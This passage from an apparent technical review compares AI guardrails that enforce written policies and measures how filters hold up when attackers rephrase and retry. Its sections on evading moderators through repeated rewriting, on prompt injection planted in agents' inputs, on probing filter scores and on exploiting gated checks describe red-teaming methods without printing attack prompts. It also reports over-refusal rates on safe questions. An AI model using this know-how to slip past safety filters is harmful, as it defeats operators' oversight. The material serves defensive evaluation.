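| DynaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 81.1% | 73.1% |

Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1% even though the researchers had added each policy to its instructions as a custom category. Adding business rules to a guard that was not trained to apply them will therefore probably help little. Training on more examples of general harm doesn't help much either. It raised the DynaBench score of one small model, Qwen3-4B, from 26.7% to 33.3%, while training on the policies raised it to 75.4%.

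The trained models' F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because nearly half of the test conversations break a rule. A guard that flagged every conversation would score 66%. The smallest DynaGuard does no better than that, and the largest scores seven points higher.

Longer policies and conversations lower accuracy, though much less in the larger trained models. Qwen3-8B, which had no policy training, fell below 50% accuracy on policies of more than 31 rules and conversations of more than six turns. The smallest DynaGuard stayed above 50% up to 35 rules and seven turns, and the 8-billion-parameter version did so up to 91 rules and 13 turns, the limits of the test. Staying above 50% is a low standard, since a guard that always gave the same verdict would be right about half the time.

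The accuracy of the largest DynaGuard model depends more on the kind of rule than on the number of rules. The model misjudged 73.4% of cases that required factual knowledge, 60.7% of those with multi-clause rules and 53.4% of those that required counting, but only 1.4% of those with industry-specific rules. Each figure probably comes from a few dozen conversations, but an airline would still do better with "never promise a refund" than with "promise only refunds that our fare conditions allow", because the guard can apply the second rule only if it has the fare conditions.

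### Trained guards on unfamiliar rules

A second group repeated the DynaBench test and added one of its own. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained a guard to check the records of AI agents, including the actions they take through other software. Many of its training examples come in pairs. In some pairs the agent does the same thing under two policies, one that permits it and one that forbids it. In others the policy stays the same and the agent's behaviour changes. The guard therefore can't learn that an action such as sending a document is always harmful or always harmless. It also has to list every rule the agent broke. (An unrelated guard with the same name, which *AdaGuard* (2026) introduced a month later, checks text from users against a numbered list of policies.)

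The error rates below follow from the precision and recall that Feng and colleagues report. Their own test, AdaptiveSafety, has 500 records that break a rule and 500 that do not.

| Guard | DynaBench: missed | DynaBench: wrongly flagged | AdaptiveSafety: missed | AdaptiveSafety: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 98% | 0% | 74% | 8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 31% | 9% | 27% | 45% |
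| AdaGuard-8B | 25% | 21% | 18% | 3% |
| Jev | 28% | 5% | 12% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 9% | 6% | 42% |

Both trained guards have much higher false-positive rates on the other team's test than on their own. AdaGuard's rises from 3% to 21%, and DynaGuard's from 9% to 45%. An insurer's policy would be unfamiliar to both guards, so their developers' own results are a poor guide to how they would perform under it.

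AdaGuard lost little accuracy on long policies. Its accuracy on AdaptiveSafety was 88.4% with 51 to 100 rules, compared with 89.5% overall. It named exactly the right set of broken rules in 77.1% of cases.

### Rules that change after training

The main attraction of a written policy is that the operator can change it quickly. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, presents a guardrail that checks text and images against whatever rules are in force, and tests whether it follows rule changes. The 2,000 test cases include 500 in which normally acceptable content breaks a newly added rule, and another 500 in which normally forbidden content is acceptable because no active rule covers it.

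In its slowest and most careful mode, SingGuard caught 57% of the newly forbidden content, compared with 38% for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B. The training helped, but an operator who only adds a ban may still let through more than two fifths of the content it covers. SingGuard did better on content that its built-in categories already treat as harmful, catching 76% when a new rule replaced the usual one. It seems to rely partly on those categories even when the operator's rules differ from them.

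Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe a more limited kind of customisation, in which the operator chooses from the guard's harm categories rather than writing new rules. Each request can specify which categories to check and what threshold to use. For example, a bank could concentrate on data leaks and fraudulent advice, while a creative writing service could switch off the filter for political content.

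OpenGuardrails averaged an F1 of 87.1% on six English prompt tests, two points above the next best guard. This score measures the detector's quality. Wang and Li did not compare a customised configuration with the default, so their results don't show how much choosing categories and thresholds adds.

### Exceptions and overlapping rules

Real policies contain exceptions, which guards handle poorly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) tested 15 guards and general-purpose models on 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The policies average about 20 rules, and the model has to identify exactly which ones the conversation breaks. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15, did this in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3% when exceptions and conditions linked the rules, and 12.9% when the policy also relied on invented concepts.

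A filter would make the wrong decision less often than these percentages suggest. It can name the wrong rule and still be right to block. Errors also accumulate across rules, so a guard that judges each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 20 right in only 54% of cases. On the same assumption, the drop to 35.3% means that errors per rule rise from about 3% to about 5%, which is still a large increase for a policy whose rules are otherwise the same.

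OpenAI found a similar difficulty with its own guard. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) counts an answer as correct only if the guard classifies a text correctly under every policy it receives. The larger version, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, did so 46.3% of the time, and a stronger internal OpenAI model did so 52.2% of the time.

Exceptions can also let harmful prompts through even when the guard understands the rules, because it may be unable to check the user's claims. In one SafePyramid conversation, the user mentions an approaching deadline and pressure from an editor, which triggers an exception to the ordinary rule. The guard cannot check whether the editor exists. Similarly, if an insurer forbids detailed questions about staged accidents but makes an exception for fraud investigators, anyone can claim to be an investigator.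 The insurer should tie the exception to something its software can verify, such as a staff login.

### How much detail the policy needs

A longer policy gives a guard more to misread, but it can also help the guard catch much more. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tests a filter meant to stop confidential information from leaking through AI coding assistants. The paper runs one model on the same 927 prompts with different instructions.

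| Instructions to the guard | Caught | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 60.1% | 1.6% |
| Irrelevant text as long as the policy | 59.2% | 13.8% |
| The policy as structured data | 92.7% | 1.3% |
| The policy in plain language | 96.5% | 3.0% |

Writing out the policy cut the miss rate from about 40% to 3.5%. The irrelevant text did not improve detection and caused many false alarms, so the improvement came from the policy's content, not its length. If 1% of prompts were violations, the full policy would add about four false blocks for each extra violation caught. In the comparable calculation for softly worded requests, lowering the thresholds on WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 would add 22 and 63 false blocks, respectively, for each extra violation caught.

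The comparison somewhat favours the policy, because one line is a weak baseline. The one-line version's overall accuracy of 64.6% is also lower than its two error rates can explain, so the test must count some other kind of mistake. But an operator can try a fuller description in an afternoon, and on these figures should do so before changing the threshold.

Rules written into the assistant's own instructions are less dependable than a separate guard. *SOCpilot* (2026) used 200 real cases to examine language models that help security teams respond to incidents. Adding the organisation's policy to the prompt improved GPT-5.2's compliance but worsened Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

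### Limiting the assistant to its topic

An operator can usually say what its assistant is for, even though it cannot list every harmful request. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), working mainly at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, therefore built a classifier that reads the developer's instructions to the assistant together with the user's prompt and estimates the probability that the prompt is off-topic. Because the instructions are part of the input, the same classifier can be used for a new assistant without retraining. The team had no real user data before launch, so it trained the classifier on examples written by GPT-4o.

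They then tried the filter on collections of harmful prompts, pairing each prompt with a randomly chosen assistant. One version blocked 99% of HarmBench, 97% of TrustLLM and 86% of a collection of locally relevant harmful prompts. A second version blocked 83%, 78% and 74%, although it had done slightly better on the synthetic test. Both versions blocked prompts because they were unrelated to the assistant's purpose, without having learned to recognize harm. For example, a request for weapon instructions has nothing to do with healthcare policy.

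But pairing prompts at random makes the task easy. The customer who wants to pass off an old dent as new damage is writing about insurance, so even a perfect topic filter would let the request through, and the insurer would still need its fraud rule.

A filter for off-topic requests may also add little if the model already follows its instructions. On synthetic prompts, the best filter caught 99% of off-topic requests with 99% precision. GPT-4o, when simply told to refuse such requests, caught 97% with 94% precision.

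The agency has used the filter internally since September 2024, and operators there typically set its threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. Chua and colleagues do not report how many harmful prompts the filter has stopped in that time.

### A filter trained for two bank applications

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from the bank JPMorgan Chase. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained small filters for a search engine over financial reports and a question-answering chatbot for a cash management product. They tested the filters on real queries from the bank's users, which people had labelled.

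The bank had plenty of harmless queries but few harmful ones to train on. The researchers therefore had one language model write queries that broke the rule, based on a description of it, while a second tried to tell these queries from real ones. A third used the second model's explanations to improve the first model's instructions, and the cycle repeated. The researchers then trained Gemma-3-1B, a small open model, on real harmless queries and the generated violations.

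The search engine's filter looks for prompt injection, and its test set has 467 safe queries and 114 unsafe ones. Before training, the model had an accuracy of 80% and an average F1 of 0.45 over the safe and unsafe classes. A filter that lets everything through would get the same scores, so the model must have caught almost nothing. After training, its accuracy was 95% and its average F1 was 0.92, which implies that it caught at least three quarters of the unsafe queries and wrongly blocked at most 7% of the safe ones.

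The chatbot's off-topic filter improved much less. Accuracy fell from 77% to 76%, while average F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.66. The later scores imply that the filter caught about 22 of 46 off-topic queries and wrongly blocked about 24 of 154 legitimate ones. Blocking that many legitimate queries is hard to justify, since most off-topic queries do no harm.

The invented examples had to be realistic. When the researchers generated them in a single pass, average F1 was 0.86 for injection but only 0.45 for off-topic queries, about the same as without training.

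GPT-5.2, which received written instructions instead of training, scored 0.73 and 0.45 on the two tests. Lakara and colleagues conclude that small trained filters beat large prompted models in specialised applications. But another language model wrote GPT-5.2's instructions, and the PolicyGuard results suggest that a carefully written policy might have narrowed the gap. OpenAI's experience supports the conclusion, as it reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when that model is given a policy.

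Even this comparison does not measure how much tuning helped the bank, because the "before" model was untrained and caught almost nothing, unlike whatever filter the applications had been using. The bank's definition of prompt injection can also include requests that break the rules without being malicious, such as asking a banking chatbot to write code.

### From a well-applied rule to fewer harmful prompts

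A guard that scores well on written rules reduces the harmful prompts reaching the model only if malicious users send prompts that the rules forbid, the existing filter misses those prompts, and the new guard recognises them. Tests of written policies measure the third condition. Zhang and colleagues criticise DynaBench on the first, because rules such as "Never use emojis" test whether an assistant follows instructions, not whether a guard can enforce a safety policy. None of the tests excludes conversations that an ordinary filter would already block.

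Of the 100,000 prompts the insurer receives each day, 200 malicious ones get past its filter, including 100 attempts at fraud. As a rough estimate, a fraud rule that worked as well as DynaGuard-8B did in the repeated DynaBench test would catch 69 of those 100, reducing the total by about a third to 131. If the rule worked only as well as SingGuard did on newly forbidden content, 143 would remain.

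The number of false blocks is much less certain. At DynaGuard's rate on that test, the insurer would wrongly block nearly 9,000 legitimate prompts a day, or 130 for each fraud attempt caught. The real number should be far lower, because DynaBench, like ML6's Dutch test, is much harder than ordinary customer messages. At a tenth of that rate, there would be 13 false blocks for each fraud attempt caught, which an insurer might well accept.

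An operator can replace these guesses with a measurement by running the old and new configurations on the same traffic, with the new one only logging its verdicts. To measure the change, reviewers need to label only the prompts on which the two configurations disagree, because those include every extra catch and every extra false block. Labelling a random sample would be inefficient, since 1,000 of the insurer's prompts would include only about two of the 200 that its filter misses.

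### Ambiguity, upkeep and rules that loosen a filter

Operators often discover that a rule is ambiguous only when a customer raises a borderline case. Hoover and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires food safety advice in any discussion of the "processing of fish", paired with a conversation in which a customer asks how to keep farmed fish healthy in hot weather. The researchers decided that the rule did not apply, but rated the ambiguity at 5 out of 10. They removed unclear rules from their training data, so their results probably overstate how well a guard would work with a company's hastily written policy.

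Rules can also conflict. An insurer might tell its assistant to explain how to complete a claim and also forbid it to help customers word claims misleadingly. Both rules apply when a customer asks whether to mention that part of the dent was already there. *SingGuard* warns that conflicting or incomplete rules may lead to inconsistent judgments. A more accurate guard would not remove the conflict, so someone at the insurer has to decide which rule comes first.

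A trained classifier needs new examples as customers' questions change, and Chua and colleagues recommend regularly sampling and labelling real queries. An operator can update a written policy just by editing it, but should then rerun its tests because a new exception can change how other rules apply.

Reading a policy also takes time. SingGuard needs 7.3 seconds per item in its careful mode and 0.4 seconds in its fast mode. The fast mode catches slightly less of the content that a policy newly forbids. A mixed mode that reasons only about doubtful cases averages 0.7 seconds and performs almost as well as the careful mode. OpenAI similarly uses small classifiers internally to select what its slower model examines.

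Some tuning is meant to let more content through. A medical service may want to block sexual content without blocking questions about anatomy, and an insurer's underwriters may need to ask about drug overdoses. In SingGuard's tests, the careful mode still blocked 28% of content that the active rules no longer covered, compared with 26% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Training the guard to follow rules had therefore made it better at enforcing new bans but no better at dropping old ones.

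When a guard does follow a looser rule, it also passes malicious prompts on the same subject. Loosening a rule therefore increases the number of harmful prompts that reach the model, even if it is the right decision for the people the service is meant to help. The insurer can limit the increase by giving its underwriters a separate tool with the looser policy and keeping the stricter policy on its public website.

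## What happens when attackers rephrase and try again

A defence fails much more often when an attacker can rewrite a blocked request and send it again. In a November 2026 study, the strongest defence failed on 9.7% of harmful goals in a fixed test and on 45.0% when the attacker had ten attempts. No published study appears to have tested the same guardrail in this way before and after an operator tuned it for one application. The available evidence on how much of the benefit of tuning remains comes from related experiments, which have produced conflicting results.

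### One wording or any wording

A fixed prompt set measures how often a filter misses one wording of each request, but an adaptive attacker can keep rephrasing and needs only one wording that works. Suppose the insurer's fraud rule blocks a customer who asks how to pass off an old dent as new damage, but the customer keeps rewriting the request and the eighth version gets a useful answer. A fixed test that includes only the first version would count this request as blocked, while a test with an adaptive attacker would count it as a failure.

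*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how much rephrasing helps harmful content evade moderation, using 5,002 Chinese posts that online platforms' moderation had missed. Seven leading general-purpose models, acting as moderators, missed an average of 38.4% of the unchanged posts. Another model then rewrote the posts over 12 rounds, using the moderator's verdicts as feedback. By the end, 80.3% of the posts got through with a recognisably harmful meaning. For GPT-5.5, which had missed the fewest unchanged posts, the rate rose from 31.7% to 73.1%. The test used posts from public platforms rather than prompts to an assistant, but a guardrail built on a prompted model does much the same job as these moderators.

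The result also depends on which model rewrites the posts. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, a DeepSeek model succeeded on 73.0% of posts and Qwen3-32B on 39.9%. GPT-5.5 succeeded on only 12.3%, mostly because it refused the task or produced harmless text. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a weak attacker rather than a strong filter.

A test that uses prompts collected from attacks on another defence is still a fixed test, even if those prompts beat that defence. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) took prompts that had defeated one protected model and replayed them once against another model with the same protection, where only 7% worked. In the moderation test, about half of the rewrites developed against one moderator also got past another. An operator can't assume that either figure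 applies to its own filter.

### Ten attempts at 300 harmful goals

Bayoumi and colleagues compared ways of protecting a model without retraining it. A "self-reminder" adds a note after the user's message telling the model to decline harmful requests. "Spotlighting" marks the user's text and tells the model to treat it as data. Their layered defence combines both with an output check. In this check, the model rereads its answer in a fresh context and replaces it with a refusal if it judges the answer harmful. None of these is a commercial guardrail, though the output check works like an output filter built on a prompted model.

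The protected models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both small and open. The fixed test sent one prompt for each of 300 harmful goals from HarmBench. In the adaptive test, a third small model, Mistral-7B, wrote its own prompt for each goal, read the reply, and revised the prompt up to nine times. A separate classifier decided whether each reply achieved the goal. The last column for each model gives the share of XSTest's 250 safe questions that the model refused.

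| Defence | Qwen: fixed prompts | Qwen: ten attempts | Qwen: safe questions refused | Llama: fixed prompts | Llama: ten attempts | Llama: safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

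Every attack success rate rose by 8 to 40 percentage points. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been even higher, about 64% for the layered defence on Qwen and 34% on Llama, so some goals must be much harder to achieve than others.

On Qwen, the layered defence prevented 24 successful attacks per 100 goals in the fixed test and 29 when the adaptive attacker had ten attempts. The undefended model also did worse under repeated attack, so the defence's reduction as a share of the undefended rate fell from 72% to 39%. Bayoumi and colleagues write that the fixed test on Qwen shows roughly three times more protection than the defences provide, which is too harsh on the layered defence. On Llama, the reduction fell only from 82% to 76%. Because the results differed between models, an operator would have to test the model it uses.

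The fixed test also gave similar results for two defences that performed very differently when attackers could try again. On Llama, the self-reminder let through 8.0% and spotlighting 7.0% in the fixed test, a difference that chance easily explains. With ten attempts, the self-reminder let through 16.3% and spotlighting 31.3%. An operator who saw only the fixed results would have had good reason to choose spotlighting, since it refused far fewer safe questions for the same apparent protection, but that choice would have nearly doubled the number of successes for attackers who made ten attempts.

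Most of the attacker's gain on Qwen came from the extra attempts. The researchers repeated the attack on 100 goals while hiding the replies, so the attacker learned only that each attempt had failed. Against the layered defence, the fixed prompts succeeded on 11 of these goals, the attacker without replies on 41, and the attacker with replies on 48. The difference between 41 and 48 could be due to chance, so vaguer refusal messages would probably help little. Limiting attempts could help a good deal, because the attacker's first attempts succeeded about as often as the fixed prompts. The researchers did not repeat this experiment on Llama.

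The layered defence gave extra protection but raised the share of safe questions refused by 10 points on Qwen and nearly 18 on Llama. Those questions come from XSTest and are deliberately difficult, so ordinary customers would see fewer refusals. Each additional point of protection also brought more refusals than the last. On Qwen, the self-reminder lowered the adaptive success rate by 11.7 points for each point of added refusals, compared with 2.9 for the layered defence.

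### The harmful prompts that a gate clears

To reduce false refusals, Bayoumi and colleagues first tried protecting the model only when a prompt looked risky. A classifier checked each prompt, and only those it flagged went through the protective steps. The classifier labeled 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks on this design.

A cleared prompt was more than four times as likely to succeed as a flagged one. On Qwen, the gated design failed on 26.3% of the fixed prompts, more than spotlighting did when applied to every prompt. Karne's tests on softly worded requests may explain this, since models tend to answer the requests that guards miss.

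The same problem affects any operator that uses a quick filter to decide which prompts get a slower, better check. Lowering the filter's threshold would not remove the weakness, because an attacker with several attempts needs only one wording that the filter clears. Bayoumi and colleagues removed the quick filter and accepted the extra refusals.

### What an output check adds

An attacker can keep rewriting a prompt until the model ignores an added instruction. The output check is harder to influence because it reads the answer without the attacker's prompt. To measure its contribution, Bayoumi and colleagues kept every answer the check suppressed. In the fixed test on Qwen, 18.3% of the attacks would have succeeded with the two added instructions alone, and the output check reduced that to 9.7%. On Llama, it reduced the rate from 6.0% to 4.0%.

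Combining spotlighting with the self-reminder, by contrast, worked almost no better than spotlighting alone, which let through 20.3% on Qwen. The two instructions also tended to fail on the same goals. Of the goals the attacker achieved against spotlighting on Qwen, it also achieved 73% against the self-reminder.

The output check caused a minority of the false refusals, 16 of 49 on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama. An operator might therefore get a better trade-off by keeping the check and dropping some of the instructions, but the researchers did not test that combination.

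The output check's value under repeated attack is less certain. The adaptive attacker never faced the two instructions without the check, so the nearest comparison is between the full layered defence and the better single instruction. The layered defence did better by 11.7 points on Qwen and by 4.7 on Llama, where the difference could be chance. The check also depends on how well the protected model recognises harm in its own answers. A separate output filter would not depend on this, but it would also miss some harmful answers.

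Other output checks have caught much less. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) examined attacks that had been confirmed to be able to produce harmful answers. Among the prompts that each system's input check missed, the output check caught 15.9% in the paper's own guardrail, 13.7% in Llama Guard 4 and 3.1% in OpenAI's moderation service. The paper's output check compares answers with about 900 stored harmful ones, so it is likely to miss an answer unlike any of them. A model that reads the answer for harm might still catch it.

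### Four filters and up to 800 attempts

Security testers can make more than ten attempts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested whether 12 published defences could be broken with any amount of effort. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers had usually reported attack success rates near zero.

Four of the 12 were filters that look for prompt injection. The researchers tested them on simulated office tasks, in which an AI agent works for an honest user and the attacker plants text in the material the agent reads. An automated search rewrote the planted text up to 800 times, using the filter's verdict and confidence score as feedback. The table gives the results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

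| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Repeated attack succeeds | Median attempts before a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Google Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard resisted the repeated attack best, but it also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Its robustness was small, even though it would have looked perfect in a test with fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that this robustness would remain if an operator tuned such a filter to an acceptable false block rate.

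The filters still made attackers need more attempts. Among successful searches, the median number of attempts to find a working text was 13 with no filter and between 21 and 46 with one. Success also depended on the protected model. When GPT-5 Mini ran the agent, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a filter, but the repeated attack succeeded 75% of the time without a filter and 56% with Model Armor.

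People did better than the automated search. More than 500 people in a competition with $20,000 in prizes found 123 successful injections against the filters, even under the strictest setting. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%. The competitors had much less information about the defences than the search did, so hiding confidence scores would not have been enough to stop them.

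These figures are poor estimates of how an insurer's content filter would perform. Prompt injection differs from asking for something harmful because the planted text may only need to make the agent send an email, which looks like ordinary office work. A customer who wants help with a false claim has to convey that request somehow, which gives the filter more to detect. Few attackers will make 800 attempts to get that help, and most commercial filters do not reveal their scores. Google has also released newer versions of Model Armor since the test. Still, the results show that none of these filters can be described as secure against a determined attacker.

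Nasr and colleagues still consider filters a "useful—but limited" part of a defence, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Someone who copies a request from a website, tries it once and gives up is making this kind of attack. A fixed test is a reasonable guide to how well a filter stops such people, provided its prompts resemble what they send.

### When rewriting weakens the attack

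Rewriting a prompt can also spoil the request. Chang and colleagues attacked their own guardrail with 1,440 prompts written to get around a small model's safety training. The guardrail first compares each prompt with about 2,400 known attacks and, if none is similar enough, with summaries of known strategies. Another model reworded each prompt for up to 20 rounds, stopping once it was no longer similar enough to a known attack to be caught by the first check.

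| Stage | Rewritten prompts | Original prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first check | 16.1% | not reported |
| Passed the whole input check | 3.3% | 6.9% |
| Produced a harmful result | 1.4% | 4.9% |

The rewritten prompts did worse than the originals, and only 20 of the 1,440 succeeded in the end. The researchers suggest that the changes that made a prompt look unfamiliar also removed some of what had made it work.

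This attacker was much weaker than the one in the layered-defence study. It tried to get past only the first check and stopped once it had, without checking whether the rest of the guardrail blocked the prompt or the model gave a harmful answer. A real attacker would judge each attempt by the model's final answer and keep trying. The experiment is good evidence that careless rewriting often fails, but it provides little evidence of how well the guardrail would work against someone who adapts to all of it.

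Another result in *GuardrailAgent* points to the same limit. With this target model, the guardrail caught every prompt built on the best-known templates, but only 76% and 78% of those from two methods that revise a prompt after each reply. Those methods had adapted their prompts to the model alone, without the guardrail in place. The guardrail wrongly blocked only 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, but its input check takes nearly seven seconds and its output check almost four more.

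The attacker also mostly failed in a second experiment, which is stronger evidence because the attacker saw the filter's score after every attempt. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), GPT-5.1 rewrote 30 harmful prompts up to 20 times each to get them past a small trained classifier. It succeeded with one prompt. With so few prompts, the true rate could be as high as about 17%, and the paper did not test stronger methods of rewriting. Even 17% is far below the 90% that Nasr and colleagues reached. Part of the difference is probably because the attacker had fewer attempts, and part because the rewritten prompts still had to request something harmful.

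### More attempts also mean more measurement errors

A test that allows many attempts can overstate attackers' success if the judge mislabels replies. Suppose the judge labels 2% of harmless replies as harmful. In a one-attempt test, this adds at most two percentage points to the success rate. In a test with more attempts, one wrong label is enough to count as a success, because the test stops at the first reply labeled harmful. An attacker who fails ten times therefore has about an 18% chance of being counted as successful.

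*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a 100% success rate from repeating unchanged requests many times, when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success. A stricter judge put the rate at 50%, and an informal review by hand put it at 42%. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

Bayoumi and colleagues argue that their comparisons are safe because one classifier scored everything. That defence is fair for comparing two protections over the same number of attempts, but weaker for comparing one attempt with ten, because ten attempts give the classifier more chances to be wrong. Some of the rise from 9.7% to 45.0% may therefore be classifier error, but probably not most of it, because many of the failed attempts would have ended in plain refusals, which a classifier seldom mistakes for harm.

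Success rates also leave out how many attempts an attacker needed. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, point out that each extra call gives the operator another chance to notice the attack and intervene. They propose a score that gives less credit to later successes. They chose the size of the discount without measuring the chance of detection, so an operator would learn more from the number of successes after one, three and ten attempts. Those figures would show how many successful attacks the operator could prevent by suspending an account after the third blocked prompt.

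### Attacks on a filter before and after tuning

To measure how well tuning works against attackers who rephrase and try again, researchers would have to attack a guardrail at its default settings, tune its categories, thresholds and rules for one application, and then let the attacker start over. They would also have to count false blocks in both rounds. The closest studies each leave out part of this test.

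In one test, blocked-phrase lists stopped almost no attacks once the wording changed. *ChannelGuard* (2026) tested filters that compare text with a list of phrases controlled by the application. With Qwen as the protected model, 24 of 30 known prompt injections succeeded without the filters and one succeeded with them. When the attacks used new wording, 19 succeeded without the filters and 18 with them. The results on Llama were similar. If an operator adds the phrases from last week's attacks to the list, rerunning those attacks is a poor test of how well the filter will stop next week's. A classifier based on a language model did better, stopping all the reworded attacks on Qwen and Llama, although 13 of 30 still succeeded on GPT-5.

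Training on a company's own examples did not reliably help either. Jian and colleagues trained three small models, each on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform that covered the same five kinds of harm as their test. They attacked each model for 12 rounds before and after the training.

| Model | Attack success before training | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
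| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

Only Qwen3-4B improved, mainly on pornographic posts, where the attack success rate fell from 98.6% to 79.0%. This result is the closest to a direct answer, and it is discouraging. But the study does not report how much the training improved the models on unchanged posts. If it improved them very little, the table shows that the training was weak, not whether a real improvement survives an attack. The test also leaves out false blocks, so it would not show whether a model had become better at passing legitimate posts.

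Retraining on the attacks themselves has worked better. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports tests of filters against attackers who know their inner workings. Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of the prompts from a standard automated attack, but none after the attacker also optimised against the filter. Adding examples of successful evasion to the training data of the paper's own detector, LADE, raised detection from 42.0% to 93.5%. The gain held when the detector was attacked again in the same way, but according to the paper, it does not guarantee protection against attacks the detector has not seen.

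Such training may help little against a different attack. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded between 96% and 100% of the time against three models trained to resist known attacks. They argue that training has to include an attacker who keeps adapting throughout. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes such a method for guards that enforce written policies. In each round, an attacker looks for new ways past the current guard, and the guard then trains on the results.

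A company can also respond by updating its guardrail faster than attacks spread. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor retrains its guardrail when staff confirm that a new kind of harmful message is getting through. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff work, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the old process. After an update aimed at requests that facilitate gambling, the miss rate for those requests fell from 57% to 1% and the false block rate fell from 18% to 1.5%.

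Sangfor's figures come from fixed test sets, and Ming and colleagues do not report letting attackers try to get past the updated guardrail. The gain could be much smaller against people who rephrase their prompts when the old wording stops working. Quick updates still shorten the time that a widely copied attack works. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

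A single guardrail can also work better against some types of harm than others. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reran its attacker against a finished guard for AI agents, allowing three rounds of refinement. Attacks on privacy and data flows succeeded 8.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% against an agent with no guard. Attacks that tamper with an agent's specifications succeeded 43.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% without the guard. Because both comparisons are with no guard, they don't show how much the guard's optimisation contributed. They do suggest that an insurer should test fraud and data theft separately.

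Operators could run the missing experiment themselves. Attacking one goal up to ten times took Bayoumi and colleagues about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card, so 300 goals against two configurations would take roughly 40 hours on similar equipment. The attacker has to start over against the tuned configuration, because replaying the prompts that beat the old configuration would be another test with fixed prompts.

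## Filters built for one narrow danger and tested by experts

The developers of the largest language models train some filters for a single danger, chiefly help with chemical and biological weapons, and pay experts to attack them. This work has made attacks much slower. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), an expert needed 10 minutes to get past one model's protection against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Both protections still failed, and a company that buys a guardrail and adjusts its settings can't make most of the changes that strengthened the second.

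### How Anthropic makes a constitutional classifier

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its filters constitutional classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The paper's example constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of restricted chemicals. It allows listing common medicines, describing household chemicals and explaining school chemistry.

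A language model without safety training then writes prompts for the items on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software produces more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and combining them with known jailbreaks, and a model generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers also add a large amount of harmless text from contractors so that the classifiers learn to recognize ordinary use. The allowed list matters most for requests near the boundary between harmful and harmless, and Sharma and colleagues call it essential for limiting false blocks.

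Anthropic trains an input classifier and an output classifier on this material. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate crosses a threshold. Users can therefore start reading immediately, without waiting for the whole answer to be checked.

The researchers set the thresholds last, trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false blocks. An operator who adjusts the thresholds of a commercial guardrail does only this last step. When attackers find a weakness, Anthropic can also extend the lists, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

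### The first bounty programme

Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting security flaws, with HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. It invited 405 people to attack an early version of the filters and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed harmful answers to nearly every question in a field. About 183 people actively took part. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

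None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five. These counts probably overstate the harm, because many of the best-scoring answers exploited the automatic grading and were less useful than their scores suggest.

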